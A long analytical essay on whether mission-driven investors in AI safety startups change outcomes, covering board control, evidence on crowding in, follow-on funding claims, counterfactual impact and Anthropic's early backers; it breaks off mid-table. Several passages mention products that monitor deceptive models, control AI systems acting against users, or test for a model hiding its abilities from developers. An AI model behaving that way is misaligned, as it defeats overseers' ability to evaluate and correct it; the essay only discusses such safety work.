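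These percentages can understate the loss of influence. Before the Series A, founders may call an early investor every week for advice and introductions. Afterwards, the new lead investor often has a board seat, better contacts and the money for the next round. Brest and Born warn that a company is most likely to drift from its mission as it grows and takes on investors who don't share that mission.

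Founders can write some protection for the mission into the company's rules. Apollo Research has reserved two seats on its planned six-person board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Mission-driven investors can encourage this arrangement, but they can't fill the seats themselves.

Luthien, another organisation from Catalyze's first programme, builds tools to keep control of AI systems that may act against their users. It became a public benefit corporation because grants were too slow and because its next accelerator, Seldon Lab, required a for-profit structure. Its charter allows a separate guardian of the mission to choose a director, but Luthien has put off filling the seat. Its founders' shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than 12.5%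 of the company. This protects the mission from later investors, but only while the founders remain committed to it.

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that formal rights can do much. In an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, he argues that investors and large technology companies keep informal influence over AI startups because they supply money, computing power and data. Independent directors may also know less about the product than the founders do, and the threat of being overruled could deter both founders and investors. A mission director can vote to keep a startup's unprofitable tests for loss of control, but if the only investor willing to lead the next funding round wants them dropped, the startup may have to drop them or fail.

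## Whether early backing brings in later investors

A mission-driven investor's influence may shrink after the Series A, but its early backing may have helped the company raise that round. Causing other investors to put in money they otherwise would not have is called crowding in. Crowding in appeals to small funds because the median Series A of $17.4 million is almost 35 times as large as a $500,000 cheque. If the cheque raised the chance of such a round by only five percentage points, the company's expected later funding would rise by $870,000.

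An early backer can attract later investors through certification, which means that its decision to invest raises their opinion of the company. A Series A investor who can't judge a monitor for deceptive models may trust a specialist fund that can. Alternatively, the early money may pay for something later investors can judge for themselves, such as a prototype or a trial at an AI lab. If the monitor catches 45 of the 50 failures the lab planted, the Series A investor can judge it by that result, with little need to know who paid for the trial.

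Certification depends on who invests, so another investor with the same $500,000 may be unable to provide it. But a trial works equally well whoever pays for it, so if someone else would have supplied the $500,000, the mission-driven investor did not bring in any additional investors by funding it.

### What a backer's judgement is worth

Suppose 20% of AI safety startups are good, in the narrow sense that a later investor would earn an adequate return on them. Suppose also that a specialist fund backs 60% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones. Out of 100 startups, it backs 12 of the 20 good ones and 12 of the 80 bad ones, so half the companies it backs are good. A later investor who knows only that the specialist backed a company should raise its estimate of the chance that the company is good from 20% to 50%.

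A mission-driven fund might also back 60% of the good startups, but 50% of the bad ones too, because they would do useful safety work even if they never made money. It backs 12 good companies and 40 bad ones, so only about 23% of its companies are good. A later investor learns almost nothing about returns from its backing. The fund may be just as skilled as the specialist, but it is choosing for useful safety work, which the later investor doesn't care about.

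An investor therefore has to trade one kind of additionality against another. Funding companies that ordinary investors refuse for sound financial reasons can make a large direct difference, but it makes the fund's backing less useful to companies that could raise ordinary money. One remedy is to buy shares only in companies that look financially sound and give grants to the rest. In the example, 28 of the 40 bad companies would get grants instead, and a company whose shares the fund bought would again have a 50% chance of being good. This would work only if later investors knew about the policy, and those who did would think less of any company that had received only a grant.

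Even a trusted specialist's backing brings in a later investor only if it changes that investor's decision. Suppose a Series A investor will lead a round if it thinks a startup has more than a 40% chance of being good. The specialist's backing raises the investor's estimate for an average startup from 20% to 50%, which is enough. For a startup with several AI labs as customers, the estimate might already be 80%, and the same backing would raise it to 94%, but the investor would have led the round anyway. A startup at 5% would rise only to 17% and still be refused. The calculation also assumes that the specialist knows something the later investor doesn't. If both are relying on the founder's record at DeepMind, the later investor has already taken it into account.

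### Impact funds and later mainstream investors

The most relevant measurement comes from Isik's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Social Impact Venture Capital* (2025). Isik used Crunchbase data from 2008 to October 2022 on 55,737 venture-backed companies. Of these, 1,165 received their first round from one of 131 impact funds on a list that Cole and colleagues compiled. Isik counted the mainstream venture firms that joined each company's later rounds and found an average of 2.3.

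Companies whose first backer was an impact fund show no real difference from other companies in the number of later mainstream investors in a simple comparison. Isik found that they had about 7% fewer after adjustment, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The adjustment covered the size and stage of the first round, the company's age and industry, the backer's experience and whether any founder was a woman.

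But two opposite effects might be cancelling out. Impact funds may choose companies that mainstream investors find unattractive and then make them more attractive. To separate the two effects, Isik used the availability of impact funding in a company's country, industry and year as an instrumental variable. This is something that affects whether a company's first backer is an impact fund but should not otherwise affect how many mainstream investors come later. Founders raising money when impact funds were active in their country and industry were more likely to get one as their first backer, whatever the quality of their company.

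On this estimate, impact-backed companies attracted 1.42 times as many later mainstream investors as they would have with a mainstream first backer, or about one extra investor for an average company. Together, the two results imply that impact funds chose companies that would otherwise have attracted about a third fewer mainstream investors than usual.

Isik repeated the analysis for different kinds of company and backer. The table converts the estimates into multiples, where 1 means no effect.

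| How Isik split the companies | Group where certification should matter more | Group where it should matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Company's age at first round | Younger: 1.88 | Older: 1.17 (could be chance) |
| Type of first round | Seed: 2.25 | Later stage: 0.96 (could be chance) |
| Backer's past deals in the company's city | Many: 2.59 | Few: 1.05 (could be chance) |
| Backer's past deals in the company's industry | Many: 1.72 | Few: 1.16 (could be chance) |

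One would expect this pattern from certification. Outsiders have little evidence for judging a young company, so they give more weight to someone else's opinion, especially if that person knows the field. Money alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, because the companies in both groups raised venture money and Isik adjusted for the amount. Experienced impact funds might also have given their companies more help, which would produce a similar pattern.

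There are good reasons to doubt the 1.42 figure, however. Impact funds may be most active in sectors and years that are popular with all investors. A climate company that raised its first round in a boom would have attracted more later investors whoever backed it. Isik's tables list adjustments for industry but none for year or country, so the effect of a boom could be mistaken for certification. The figure could also be too low. A company first funded in 2021 had little time to raise another round by October 2022, so if impact money was most plentiful in the later years, the method would understate its effect.

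The largest estimate is the hardest to believe. Among backers with many past deals in the company's city, the simple comparison shows about 8% fewer later investors for impact-backed companies, while the instrumental variable estimate shows 2.59 times as many. Both can be right only if impact funds chose companies that would otherwise have attracted 36% as many mainstream investors as comparable companies. Such a strong preference for unpopular companies would be surprising, and a flaw in the instrument seems at least as likely.

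Isik also concludes that many social ventures would have gone unfunded without impact funds. The data can't show this, because every company in the sample raised venture money. The study only compares companies whose first backer was an impact fund with those whose first backer was a mainstream fund. It also measures how many investors companies attracted rather than the amount they raised, so a company that raises $1 million from each of four firms scores four times as high as one that raises $20 million from a single firm.

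In a straightforward comparison, companies that began with an impact fund did not end up short of mainstream investors, which is mildly reassuring for an AI safety startup. The case that early backing helps bring in later investors is weaker. It is strongest when the early backers are specialists investing in a field they know.

In another paper in the thesis, Isik studied 8,300 ventures and found that earlier investment from angels (individuals investing their own cash) attracted private venture firms more than earlier grants did, while grants were better at attracting government-backed venture firms. Impact funds responded to the combination of the two. Isik matched similar companies but couldn't rule out other causes, such as angels introducing founders to venture firms they already knew. If the pattern holds for AI safety startups, a grant from an AI safety funder will do little by itself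 to attract a mainstream Series A investor.

### Grants that pay for a prototype

A grant can still attract investors through what it pays for. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied small energy companies that applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy. These data have a great advantage over Isik's because they include the applicants that were turned down.

The grants come in two stages, as Howell (2019) explains in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*. In 2013, the first stage paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to prove a concept, and the second paid up to $1 million for a fuller demonstration. Each competition had an average of 11 applicants and 1.7 winners. Officials ranked the applicants before they knew how many would win. If there were two awards, the company ranked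 second got the money and the company ranked third did not, though the two were probably similar in quality.

Howell compared companies just above and just below these cutoffs in competitions from 1995 to 2013, a method called regression discontinuity. In an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), Howell found that a first-stage award raised a company's chance of later venture capital from 10% to 19%. The published paper also reports that the chance roughly doubled. The losing companies could look for money elsewhere, so the nine-point gap already accounts for any replacement funding they found.

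The design can't show why the awards worked, because winners get both cash and a public endorsement. Investors can find out who won, but the rankings are confidential, so a company that barely won gets the same endorsement as one that won easily. Howell nevertheless thinks the endorsement probably doesn't explain the effect. According to a 2016 presentation at the National Academies, the awards probably worked by helping companies build prototypes, which reduced technical risk and made outside finance cheaper.

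The second-stage grants support this view. Companies had to show progress to win one, so it should have been at least as good an endorsement as a first-stage grant. Yet according to slides from the National Academies, second-stage grants had no effect on venture capital. Each competition had too few applicants for Howell to compare narrow winners with narrow losers, and the simpler comparison should have overstated the grants' effect if the losers were weaker companies. But almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* reports that Howell found signs that the less promising companies were the ones applying (adverse selection). Investors may have known this and thought less of a second-stage award.

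The same slides give another explanation for the first-stage effect. The government takes no shares in return for a grant, so the founders still own more of the company when a venture firm invests, and the firm can take a reasonable stake without leaving them too little. A seed investment can't help in this way because the investor takes shares.

Earlier research on these federal grants was less encouraging. Wallsten's 2000 study, as summarised in the 2016 presentation, compared 367 winning companies with 90 rejected ones and found that the grants crowded out private research spending. Lerner found in 1999 that winners grew faster than similar companies, but only in regions with a lot of venture activity and only if they had won no previous awards. Neither study had data as good as Howell's rankings for identifying which losers had nearly won.

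In AI safety, the nine-point effect should be largest for startups whose product is expensive to demonstrate and that have no other investor willing to fund the demonstration. New energy technology is expensive to demonstrate and very difficult for investors to vet. A startup that makes tamper-detecting hardware for AI chips is in much the same position, and $150,000 for a working device could greatly improve its chances of attracting later investors. The effect should be smaller for a software monitor, because two engineers can often build a first version before they raise anything. It should also be smaller when other investors are waiting to join a startup's seed round, since a founder who narrowly misses one cheque will soon get another and build the same prototype.

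### Angel groups

Seed investors more closely resemble angel groups, whose members hear pitches together and invest their own money. *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2011) uses confidential records from two large American groups, Tech Coast Angels and CommonAngels, on companies that pitched to them between 2001 and 2006.

Tech Coast Angels recorded how many members were interested in each company. It funded 17% of the companies that interested 15 to 19 members and 38% of those that interested 20 to 24. Kerr and colleagues treated this jump as a threshold. Companies on either side were similar in size, industry and stage, so a few members' tastes could decide whether a company got the money. At CommonAngels, the threshold was based on how many members gave a pitch nearly full marks. Together, the two groups supplied 130 companies fairly close to the thresholds.

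Among those 130, the companies that the angels funded were 21 to 27 percentage points more likely to raise money later than the companies they rejected, but the angels may have picked companies with better prospects. When Kerr and colleagues compared companies above and below the threshold instead, those above it were 7 points more likely to raise later money before adjustments and 3 points less likely after them. Either difference could be due to chance. Companies above the threshold were still 22 to 25 points more likely to survive to the end of 2010. Kerr and colleagues suggest that money may not be the main thing angel groups contribute.

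The study did not detect an effect on later funding, but this is only weak evidence that there is none. Crossing the threshold raised a company's chance of getting angel money by only about 32 points, because the angels funded some companies below it and turned down many above it. If angel money raised the chance of later funding by 21 points, companies above the threshold would be only about 7 points more likely to get later funding, which matches the unadjusted result. With 130 companies, the margin of error is about plus or minus 17 points. The results are therefore compatible with substantial crowding in, but they aren't good evidence for it.

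Kerr and colleagues also checked whether angel backing helped startups attract more prestigious investors later, judging prestige by the size and age of the venture funds. They found no material difference. This counts against certification in particular, since founders often hope that backing from a respected angel group will bring in the best-known venture firms.

### Government money alongside private money

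Canada's subsidised venture funds may have driven away more private money than they supplied, but the international evidence is more favourable to government funds. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies in several countries by type of backer. Companies with both government-sponsored and private backers raised more money than those with only private backers, and much more than those with only government-sponsored backers. Markets with more government-sponsored funding also had more venture-backed companies and more venture money per company.

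Brander and colleagues conclude that government venture money largely adds to private money rather than displacing it. Their market-level results matter most here, because a promising company may attract both kinds of investor without either influencing the other. But governments may put more money into venture markets that are already growing, which would produce the same association.

The share of government money seems to matter. In the 2010 version, Brander, Du and Hellmann found that companies with a moderate share were more likely to be sold or go public than those with only private funding, while companies with a large share were less likely. Their tests suggested that hidden differences between the companies could not explain this. A mission-driven investor that supplies $500,000 of a $3 million round probably provides a moderate share. A startup that gets nearly all its money from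 such investors is closer to the companies with a large share, though it may depend on them because nobody else wanted to invest.

Government funds differ from AI safety funds in expertise as well as motive. Their backing may also make later investors more confident that a company will get permits or public contracts, and a small private fund can't provide that confidence.

### When an early backer doesn't reinvest

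An early backer can also put later investors off by declining to invest again. Once the backer has watched a company from the inside for 18 months, outsiders learn more from whether it reinvests than they did from its first investment.

Suppose the specialist fund described earlier, half of whose companies are good, reinvests in 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 companies, it reinvests in 45 good ones and 20 bad ones, so a company it reinvests in has a 69% chance of being good, up from 50%. It declines to reinvest in 5 good ones and 30 bad ones, so a company it declines has a 14% chance. That company looks worse than one the fund never backed, whose chance of being good started at 20%.

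A specialist fund's absence from a later round hurts a company only if outsiders believe that the fund could have invested again. Keeping a 3.33% stake through a median Series A costs $580,000. If a fund made 20 first investments of $500,000 and ten of those companies reached a Series A, it would need $5.8 million in reserve on top of its original $10 million. Many small funds don't have that reserve. If outsiders know that the specialist is out of money four times in five, its absence lowers their estimate of the chance that a company is good only from 50% to 47%.

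A small fund therefore helps its companies by announcing from the start that it writes only first cheques, though it then can't help with bridge rounds. A fund with some reserves has to choose which companies to support, and each choice gives later investors a reason to doubt the others.

There is little direct evidence on how investors react to such refusals. The closest evidence is Kerr and colleagues' breakdown of who took part in the later rounds. When they left out rounds that the original angels had joined, the advantage of angel-funded companies fell from 21–27 points to 8–12 points, and the remaining advantage could be due to chance. Outsiders may have wanted to see the angels put in more money before committing their own. Or the angels may have joined rounds that were going to happen anyway, to keep their share of a promising company.

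### Halcyon's $300 million

Investors who want to show that they attract other investors usually report follow-on funding, the total that their companies later raised. According to Mike McCormick's profile in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, Halcyon helped founders launch more than 20 organisations and companies in two years, and helped them raise over $300 million in follow-on funding.

The profile gives no breakdown of the total. Goodfire, Halcyon's best-known success, has raised $207 million in its three announced rounds. If the total includes all of that money, Goodfire accounts for about two-thirds of it. But McCormick dates Halcyon's founding to 2023, so "two years" suggests the claim was written in 2025, before Goodfire's $150 million Series B. If so, Goodfire had raised only $57 million by then, and the other organisations must have raised most of the total. Some of them are nonprofits,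 so part of the total may be grants from donors who would otherwise have given to other AI safety groups.

Total follow-on funding doesn't measure how much investment a fund's backing brought in, because it includes money the companies would have raised anyway. Suppose a fund backs ten startups, each with a 50% chance of raising a median Series A of $17.4 million without its help. Together, they could expect to raise $87 million. If the fund's backing raises each startup's chance to 60%, the expected total rises to $104.4 million. The fund could truthfully report $104.4 million in follow-on funding, but its backing would have brought in only $17.4 million, a sixth of the total.

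A fund that picks popular companies will report a high total of follow-on investment even if its backing has no effect. A rising market can also produce a high total. The relevant comparison is with similar companies that the fund nearly backed. Kerr and colleagues estimated that comparing funded companies with all rejected ones, instead of those near the funding threshold, would have overstated the effects of angel funding by about 25%. A follow-on total involves no comparison, so it could exaggerate a fund's effect by far more.

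Halcyon may have changed how Goodfire's money was used more than how much was raised. If Eric Ho would otherwise have raised $100 million for an ordinary software company, Halcyon's main effect was to redirect that money to interpretability. That could be very valuable, but it is different from persuading investors to put in more.

Adding up several funders' totals can also count the same money more than once. Seven named funds took part in Goodfire's seed round, and Halcyon had already given Ho a grant. If all eight reported the $150 million Series B as follow-on funding, they would together report $1.2 billion. Each funder's figure would be accurate, because each had supported a company that later raised $150 million. At least four of the seven funds, including Juniper, are also on Goodfire's list of Series B investors, so they would be counting some of their own money as follow-on funding.

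Dividing the $150 million equally among the eight would stop the double counting, but it wouldn't show how much any of them caused. Suppose a Series A investor will lead a $10 million round only if two specialist funds have both backed the company. Each fund can then claim the full $10 million. If either fund's backing would have been enough, neither made a difference given the other's, though together they still brought in the $10 million. A donor who supports both funds should count the $10 million once in either case, but a donor deciding whether to support one of them needs to know which case applies.

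### Is the attracted money a gain?

A common argument for starting companies instead of nonprofits is that when an early backer does bring in a venture firm, the firm's money takes almost nothing away from other safety work. A grant-maker worried about AI would probably have funded other safety work otherwise, whereas the venture firm would have funded something unrelated to safety.

If a grant-maker's next-best project does 80% as much good per dollar as a startup's safety work, moving $1 million from that project to the startup gains $200,000 worth of safety work. If a venture firm's money would otherwise have done no good, and the startup spends 40% of it on safety, $1 million from the firm gains $400,000 worth. In that case, venture money is the better source as long as more than 20% of it pays for safety work. Under the invented odds used earlier for a general venture fund, the fund's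 next-best investment was slightly harmful because some of the money would have gone to AI capabilities. Counting this avoided harm raises the gain from $400,000 to $550,000.

The argument is sound if the later money comes from outside the field. But a venture firm that wants one AI assurance company in its portfolio may choose a startup because an impressive specialist investor has backed it, and turn down another that would have done similar work. The specialist's backing has then only changed which company the firm funds, and the gain is limited to how much better that company is than the one turned down.

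The share of money spent on safety may also fall once new investors arrive. Suppose a startup spends 60% of its $3 million seed round, or $1.8 million, on tests for loss of control. It then raises $17.4 million from investors who want a security product that many companies will buy, and the share falls to 10%. The startup would spend $1.74 million of the new round on the tests, slightly less than before, even though the round is nearly six times as large.

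The Series A may still have been worthwhile, because the startup might have closed without it, and $1.74 million of testing is better than none. The security product may also be useful, particularly if customers run it every day. But a mission-driven investor who helped arrange the round would overstate the gain for safety by counting all $17.4 million. A grant of $1.8 million would have paid for slightly more testing without adding shareholders who wanted something else.

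One paper in Isik's thesis treats the arrival of mainstream venture firms as a success for impact funds. Another, on American metropolitan areas from 2013 to 2022, finds that more mainstream venture investment is associated with stronger growth in businesses, jobs and average income, but also with greater income inequality. Impact investment is not associated with greater inequality. An impact fund that aims to reduce inequality might therefore help its companies but undermine its own aim by attracting mainstream investors. Mainstream investment could likewise help an AI safety startup grow while working against safety, though nobody has measured whether it does.

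The effect of early backing depends largely on which investors it attracts. A fund that owns 3.33% of a startup can choose which investors to introduce and what to tell them about the company, though it can't choose who leads the Series A. If it presents the startup as an agent-security business that also runs some unprofitable tests, it will attract investors who expect the tests to end. Describing the tests honestly as a permanent cost will deter some investors and make the round harder to fill. It may be better to pay for the tests with a grant and raise venture money for the product, as Apollo Research hopes to do for part of its research.

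## Whether the company's work would have been done anyway

An early backer can rescue a startup or bring in the investors who let it grow, but this changes nothing outside the company if a rival would have sold the same labs an equally good monitor.

Doing the work sooner still has some value. Suppose AI agents at one lab attempt ten harmful actions a month. A basic monitor catches four of them, and a startup's monitor would catch six. If the lab's own engineers would have matched the startup's monitor nine months later, the startup's monitor would catch 18 more harmful actions over those nine months (two a month) and no more than the lab's own after that.

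A nine-month head start matters more if very dangerous AI could arrive soon. Suppose a startup will finish a test for a dangerous ability in 12 months, and someone else would otherwise finish one in 21. The test does the most good if it is ready before a lab builds a system with that ability. If the system is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 60 months, there is a 15% chance that it arrives in the nine months when only the startup's test exists. If the range is 36 months, the chance is 25%. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and an incubator for founders, argues similarly that even if someone would inevitably build a company, building it six months sooner could determine whether its safety product is available in time.

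### Who else might do the work

A rival startup is usually the quickest substitute. If several companies already have working products, customers can switch in the time it takes to sign a contract, perhaps two months. If the only rival is two people with an idea, the delay could easily be a year. An investor can ask customers, who know most about this, what they would buy if the startup closed.

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded the safety startup Andon Labs, thinks safety startups have few rivals. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, he advises founders to charge more because customers who turn them down often have no alternative. But he also says the pool of customers is often small, which may be why no other company has tried to serve them.

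Profitable gaps in a market can stay open for a long time. BlueDot gives the example of Stripe, a payments company founded in 2010, even though people had been paying online since the 1990s. But Stripe is a famous success, and people rarely talk about gaps that were filled within months, so the example is weak evidence of how long a typical gap lasts.

An AI lab's own team knows the lab's models better than any outsider and doesn't have to find a customer. The lab would probably do the company's work itself if it already has people working on the problem or is hiring them. If two engineers could build the tool in three months, then without the company the lab would have it about three months after deciding to build it, but the lab may never decide to. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) that labs are too busy racing one another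 to cover all the safety research.

Access also matters. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing only the finished version of a model could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. It wants outside testers to have the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this, but if Apollo is right, a lab's own staff are currently better placed to find many problems. They still can't give an independent opinion, however good their tests are. Labs can therefore replace a startup that sells them a tool more easily than one that publishes its own judgement of their models.

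A nonprofit is a likely substitute if its researchers already have a grant for the work or have released a free prototype. Hobbhahn points to Inspect and Docent, tools for testing models and observing agents, which nonprofit organisations built but companies could have built. An investor in a startup with a similar tool should count only what the startup's tool adds to the free one. If funders already like an idea, six to twelve months is a reasonable guess for how long a nonprofit would need to win a grant and hire a team.

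Large projects are harder for nonprofits to take over. Hobbhahn expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. BlueDot notes that Flapping Airplanes, an AI startup, raised $180 million in one round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grant-makers give in a year.

Philanthropists may soon have much more to spend. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price in the company's November stock market debut. If 1% of that went to AI safety, nonprofits would have another $1.1 billion. The founders haven't said it will, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. But an investor who assumes today that no grant-maker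 could fund a project may be wrong within a year or two.

Security vendors would be the slowest to replace a startup's work on loss of control, though perhaps the fastest to replace its work on guardrails, which larger products are already absorbing. A vendor adds a feature when its customers ask for it, and might then need about a year to build it. If a danger hasn't hurt any customers yet, they may not ask for protection until after an accident. Hobbhahn thinks profit-driven companies would therefore arrive too late, and would struggle to replace the experience of people who have studied these risks for years.

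Hobbhahn runs a safety company, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He also argues that a well-calibrated monitoring system is easy to adapt to new kinds of failure, which is a good reason to build one now for ordinary customers. But if he is right, a security vendor with a good monitor could adapt it too, and the delay might be months instead of years.

The chance that someone else would do the startup's work can be high even when no single organization is likely to. If a rival, a lab, a nonprofit and a vendor each have an independent 50% chance of producing an equivalent within a year, there is only a 6% chance that none of them does. But in practice their decisions are linked. If hardly anyone believes that a danger is real, all four will probably ignore it, and the startup's work may be years ahead of anyone else's.

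### What the founders and staff would have done

People at safety startups would often have done the same work elsewhere. Goodfire's chief scientist, for example, could have kept studying interpretability at DeepMind, whereas Eric Ho came from outside the field.

Suppose five people start a company, and each does one unit of safety work a year. Two of them left an AI lab, where each would have done 0.7 units on the same problem. One left a nonprofit and would have done 0.9. The other two left ordinary software companies and would have done none. The startup does five units, but its people would have done 2.3 anyway, so the gain is 2.7. If the lab then fills its two vacancies with newcomers to safety who do half as much as the people who left would have done there, the gain rises to 3.4.

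Petersson and BlueDot advise people to found startups rather than join big labs. Petersson thinks it is harder, though not impossible, to build something in a lab's hierarchy that wouldn't have happened without you. BlueDot adds that most AI is used outside the labs, by businesses and governments. These arguments are reasonable for someone who would be one of 50 people on a lab's safety team, but weaker for someone whose work depends on seeing a model during training.

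In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains a move from a grant-maker to a lab, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. If a startup had recruited Carlsmith instead, it would have had to subtract the value of that work from its own impact.

An investment in an existing team can look more important than it is. Apollo Research, for example, was already testing leading models before it became a company. Apollo says it made the change mainly because it could not meet growing demand as a nonprofit, and that the new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property. Without the seed round, Apollo would probably still have done much of the same research. Its investors can fairly take some credit for the new product team and any faster growth, but not for the research Apollo was already doing.

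### The case for more safety startups, and the replies

Supporters of safety startups say these companies add people and money to the field instead of moving them around within it. BlueDot states this assumption when it discusses trade secrets. If a company keeps its findings secret but its researchers are new to the field, their research would not have been done otherwise. If it hired them from nonprofits that would have published their work, the public loses findings it would otherwise have had.

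BlueDot also thinks revenue is a useful check. A research group can survive for years by persuading grant-makers that its work matters, whereas a company soon learns whether anyone will use its product. Because an AI agent's request passes through several companies' software, there are many places to add a safety check, just as payment processors can stop fraud before it reaches a bank. BlueDot has a stake in this view, since it runs an incubator and one of the essay's two authors is building a safety company. The fraud comparison is a good one, but banks and card companies pay to stop fraud because they lose money to it. Sales are a poor guide to the value of a test whose benefits go mostly to the public.

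Critics answer that companies end up doing whatever attracts investors. Hobbhahn largely agrees, and calls this "getting pulled sideways". A company may start by selling safety tests to labs, then find that the labs pay more for tests of general ability and for environments to train their models in. Or the labs may be too small a market, so the company builds a product for ordinary businesses and learns nothing about the most advanced systems from it. At each step the founders can tell themselves that more revenue now will pay for more safety later. Hobbhahn admits he worries about doing this himself.

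His remedy is to choose a business in which improving the product for customers also makes the most advanced AI safer. If what the company learns from customers doesn't carry over to those systems, he thinks selling a product does more harm than good. By this standard, theoretical research and most governance work belong in nonprofits. He considers safety monitoring the most promising business, but concedes that nobody has yet verified this in practice. A company that sells an unrelated product to subsidise its research fails the test, because its best engineers have to work on the product whenever money is short.

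One reader of Hobbhahn's post disagreed with planning so carefully. The reader argued that most successful startups change direction at least once, so founders should sell whatever people will buy, then return to safety with more money and a bigger team. That could work if the founders still control the company by then and still want to work on safety, but an investor choosing between safety startups today has little reason to count on either.

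Supporters instead suggest finding investors who will wait longer and who understand the mission. This is one of the better arguments for mission-driven money. Even if a company could have raised the same money elsewhere, such an investor might improve its work by making it easier for the founders to refuse a profitable distraction, although an owner of 3.33% can only encourage them to refuse.

Another objection is that safety products give false assurance. In a 2025 online discussion, *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a founder of Coordinal Research listed complaints that founders hear. People who build tests are told that they are doing the labs' work for them, that their methods won't work on far more capable systems, and that their work will help labs look safer than the labs are. Opinion was so unsettled that the same person might call an idea good one month and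 bad the next.

A product can also work as advertised and still increase harm. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 AI agents, each with a 1% chance of doing something seriously harmful in a year, so it can expect ten incidents a year. A monitor halves the risk, and the bank feels safe enough to run 3,000 agents, so it can now expect 15. If the bank would have run 3,000 agents anyway, the monitor has cut the expected number from 30 to 15. An investor therefore needs to know whether customers buy the product to protect agents they already use, or to win approval for agents they otherwise wouldn't use.

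The danger is greater for products that automate research. A reader who replied to *The case for AGI safety products* worried that a tool that could do much of the technical work of AI safety would mostly make AI more capable, and that Apollo might sell it. The reader also thought such a company could find many realistic examples of misbehaving models, which researchers badly need, if it could solve the problem of customer privacy.

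Supporters think that any accidental boost to AI capabilities would be negligible, because far more people and money already go into capabilities. That is plausible for a monitor or an interpretability tool, but much less so for a company that builds leading models. In the Coordinal discussion, one critic first claimed that every company founded by safety-conscious people had made things worse. The critic later limited this claim to companies developing general-purpose models at the frontier, and said that narrower companies were probably beneficial.

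Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, took a more favorable view of startups in the same discussion. He thought very few were harmful, and that those few usually bet on building very powerful AI or speeding up AI research. But he said people worried about AI are unusually likely to make those bets, because they expected it to become powerful before most investors did, and the most profitable way to use that insight is to build powerful AI.

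### Early money for Anthropic

Anthropic is the most consequential example. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded it in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who regards advanced AI as a threat to humanity, led its $124 million Series A, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook with similar concerns, was another early investor.

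Tallinn was glad to see a lab that cared about safety, but he worried from the start that another competitor would speed up development. Many people in AI policy share that fear. Scott Alexander explained on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that companies racing to build powerful AI have little time for long-term safety, whereas a single team with a clear lead could study it at its own pace. He also observed that people worried about AI keep founding AI companies and leading investment in them.

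There is a good case that Anthropic has helped. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and that it had delayed releasing Claude to deal with safety concerns. Anthropic builds leading models, so it can study their risks. It has also made its founders and early employees rich enough to give away enormous sums, and it plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund.

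There is also a serious case that it has done harm. By 2023 Tallinn thought his plan had failed, because even conscientious labs were moving too quickly to keep AI under control. He was disappointed that Anthropic hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), posted in November 2026, contains extracts from a New York Times article about Moskovitz, who had expressed concern that Anthropic, and AI generally, was advancing too fast for society to control. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market that month, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). This is more than 650 times the size of its Series A, and much of it could pay for more powerful models.

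Someone can consistently believe that a lab is dangerous and that it will be less dangerous if they work there. Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he puts the chance that technology like the company's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and doesn't think any lab has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

How much of this the early investors caused depends on whether Anthropic needed them. Their defenders say that well-known AI researchers have little trouble raising money, so venture funds would have backed Anthropic from the beginning, perhaps at a higher price. Critics think that money and approval from people worried about AI made it easier to start the company and recruit for it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without these investors, but the founders' records make the defenders' claim about money fairly convincing. Their case is weaker on recruitment,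 since safety researchers may have cared who the backers were.

Suppose Anthropic's overall effect on the world is either +100 or −100. If there was a 5% chance that Anthropic wouldn't have existed without a particular early investor, that investor's expected share of the effect is +5 or −5. If the chance was 60%, the share is +60 or −60. The more likely it is that the investor was necessary, the larger their expected share of any harm as well as any good. An early investor therefore can't take credit for making Anthropic possible and also dismiss criticism by saying that someone else would have funded it.

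An investor who is unsure whether a company will help should therefore settle that question before looking for a deal where its money would be decisive. If the company has a 55% chance of +100 and a 45% chance of −100, its expected value is +10, and an investor with a 60% chance of being decisive can expect to add +6. Swapping the two probabilities, a small change in a very uncertain judgement, makes the investment harmful, with an expected contribution of −6.

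Tallinn's stated strategy was to "displace money that doesn't care". This makes sense when a company may be harmful, because it gives a concerned investor the profits and perhaps some influence without making the company bigger. Tallinn didn't take a board seat, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher. The investor can spend the profits on safety work, as long as they can sell the shares in time for the money to be useful. The strategy works less well if the displaced investors put their money into another AI lab.

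### A crowded market and an empty one

Suppose a mission-driven investor can put $500,000 into either of two startups. One sells a popular agent-security product and has five close rivals. The other is building a test for a dangerous behaviour, such as a model hiding its abilities from its developers, and nobody else is building such a test. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Agent-security product | Test for dangerous behaviour |
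|---|---|---|
| Value of the work if nobody else could do it | 100 | 40 |
| Share that others would not do in time | 5% | 70% |
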